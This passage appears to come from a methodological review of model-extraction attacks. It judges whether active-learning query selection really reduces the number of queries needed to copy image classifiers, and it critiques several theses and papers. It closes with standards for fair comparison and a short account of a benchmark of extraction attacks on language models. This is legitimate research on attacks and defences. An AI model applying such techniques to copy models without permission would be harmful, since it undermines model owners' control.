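| MNIST | Random | 37.0% | 55.5% | 81.3% |
| | Uncertainty | +6.8 | +7.8 | +1.8 |
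| | K-center | +8.2 | +7.8 | +2.5 |
| | DFAL | +19.2 | +10.0 | +3.3 |
| | Combined | +19.7 | +16.0 | +3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 21.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| | Uncertainty | +1.6 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| | K-center | +3.6 | +3.7 | +2.9 |
| | DFAL | +6.3 | +4.6 | +2.7 |
| | Combined | +4.1 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| GTSRB | Random | 35.5% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| | Uncertainty | +7.4 | +8.2 | +1.1 |
| | K-center | +8.4 | +9.7 | +1.6 |
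| | DFAL | +14.0 | +11.2 | +2.1 |
| | Combined | +16.5 | +11.0 | +2.4 |

The gains are large at small budgets and shrink to between one and four points at 10,000 queries. At that budget they are close in size to those Pal and colleagues reported in ActiveThief, but the victims with the largest gains are different. K-center gained 4.2 points on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on GTSRB in ActiveThief, compared with 2.5, 2.9 and 1.6 here.

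At a budget of 2,500, k-center saved 31% of the queries on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on GTSRB, estimated by interpolating between the averages for random sampling. At 5,000, it saved 23%, 21% and 39%. These savings are similar to most of those in ActiveThief. The combined rule did better on MNIST, where 2,500 selected queries matched about 5,200 random ones, a saving of 52%. But its substitute agreed with the victim on only 57% of digits, so it would be of little use to an attacker.

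The thesis also claims a much larger reduction. Schmidl calculated that the attacker's 10,000 queries are about 1% of the 960,000 samples used to train an MNIST victim, but that total counts each of the 48,000 training images 20 times, once for every pass. The attacker sent 10,000 different images, which is 21% of 48,000. Random sampling also used 10,000 queries, so neither percentage measures how many queries selection saved.

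Some of the agreement figures are hard to trust, besides the two that the MNIST table repeats for different victims. With 2,500 and 5,000 queries, nine of the ten figures for the VGG16 victim on MNIST are within two points of their GTSRB counterparts. Digits and traffic signs are very different tasks, and in ActiveThief random sampling's agreement on them differed by 24 points at 10,000 queries.

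The results are also a little suspiciously consistent. Of the 180 comparisons between a selection rule and random sampling, 11 have a gap of less than one point, and the selection rule is ahead in all 11. Noise of a point or more would normally reverse a few of them. The thesis reports no repeated runs of the attacks. Its victim models were weak on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 56% to 81%.

The thesis is therefore weak evidence for the size of the savings, especially at small budgets. Its design is more useful, because using five victim models per dataset makes it less likely that a selection rule looks good only by chance on one network.

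### A student project with repeated runs

In a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Decreasing Model Stealing Querying for Black Box Adversarial Attacks*, Psathas ran each attack five times. The victim models classify MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, and both the victims and the substitutes are small networks with two convolutional layers. The attacker chose 5,000 to 20,000 queries, in batches of 1,000, from the victim's own training set of 60,000 images.

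In Psathas's experiments, every selection rule gave a more accurate substitute than random sampling on both datasets. Entropy, margin and least confidence performed about equally well. Choosing inputs far from earlier queries did slightly better than entropy, and using entropy to make a shortlist and then picking spread-out queries from it worked best. Psathas ran each setting five times but shows the results only as graphs, without numbers or error bars, so the paper gives no measured saving.

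A more basic problem with the Fashion-MNIST results is that a substitute trained on the victim's answers to all 60,000 images reached only 62.52% accuracy. A network of similar size, also with two convolutional layers, reached 92.2% as the Fashion-MNIST victim in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. The substitute's training probably went wrong, and a selection rule that helps a badly trained network may not help a good one. This could explain why selection beat random sampling here but not in the proof-of-work experiments on the same kind of pool.

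One of the rules, useful as a control, fills each batch with equal numbers of inputs from every class the substitute predicts, regardless of uncertainty or distance. It did nearly as well as entropy. If better experiments confirmed this, much of the benefit of selection would come from balancing the classes, which an attacker can do with a simple rule.

Psathas also varied the seed set from 1,000 to 5,000 queries within a budget of 10,000 and found little effect on the final accuracy of the entropy attack. Another experiment stopped the attack once the substitute's entropy changed by less than a fixed amount between rounds. An attacker who samples at random can also save queries by stopping when the substitute no longer improves, so a fair comparison of selection methods would give both attackers the same stopping rule.

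### What a fair comparison needs

Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of published attacks on image classifiers can be compared with one another. A quarter of the attack configurations they identified appear in only one or two papers. Most papers did not state their assumptions about the attacker, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer them from the experiments. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, they listed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, of which eight used active learning. The evidence on selection rules is therefore thin, and differences in pools, networks and budgets further limit what can be compared.

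The random attacker should use the same seed set, number of rounds and training after each round as the other attackers, with random draws in place of the selection rule. The experimenter can then rule out extra training as the source of a gain. A single round of random sampling is still worth including because it takes an attacker less work, but comparing against it does not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

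Experimenters should also search for good settings for random sampling, since the Marich paper describes such a search only for its own method. Attackers can tune only on data they have, and results on that data may be misleading. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attackers tend to overestimate their success when their queries are simpler than the victim's data and underestimate it when their queries are more complex. Experimenters should therefore choose settings on held-out queries from the attacker's pool and count those queries in the budget.

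The number of repeated runs depends on the noise. Suppose each run varies by σ points and the true gain is g points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

runs. With a gain of two points and a standard deviation of one point, four runs are enough. If the standard deviation is two points, as it was for random queries to the pretrained substitute in the Marich experiments, each method needs 16. A one-point gain would then need 64. Few published comparisons come close to this, and the cost is one reason. Sixteen runs at five budgets with ten rounds each require 800 trainings for every rule and victim.

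Experimenters can reduce the noise by giving each selection rule the same seed set and starting weights within a run, then comparing the rules run by run. They should also train several victim models for each task, because repeating the attack on one victim measures the noise in the attack but doesn't show whether the gain carries over to another.

*Attackers Can Do Better* shows another way to collect more evidence from the same amount of computing. Oliynyk and colleagues combined three substitute architectures, three pools, five budgets and four ways of choosing queries, for 180 attacks on each of three CIFAR-10 victims. Each combination seems to have been run only once, but an experimenter can still compare two ways of choosing queries across 45 matched pairs per victim. The largest budget, 45,000, covers every training image in each pool, so the way of choosing queries makes no difference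 and those nine pairs should be left out. The remaining 36 pairs share a victim and reuse the same pools, so they carry less information than 36 independent experiments.

To measure a saving in queries, an experimenter needs to run random sampling at larger budgets than the selection rules. ActiveThief stopped random sampling at 30,000 queries, when it had not yet matched k-center for several victims. Running it to twice the largest budget used with the selection rules would let the experimenter measure any saving of up to 50%. Each saving should come with a range calculated from repeated runs.

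*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, applies several of these standards to language models that generate text. It compares six attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each training a fresh copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The attacks share a pool of prompts from twelve datasets, and the test prompts are separate. The default budget is 1,000 queries, and four of the attacks also run with 100 and 10,000. In its results, the attacks rank differently depending on the measure, which is a reason to report both agreement and accuracy for classifiers too.

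A test of selection rules would reverse the benchmark's design by keeping the training fixed and using each rule to select a set of queries from the shared pool. Budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries would suit this test, because the gains in Schmidl's experiments were largest at the smallest budgets and had mostly disappeared by 10,000.
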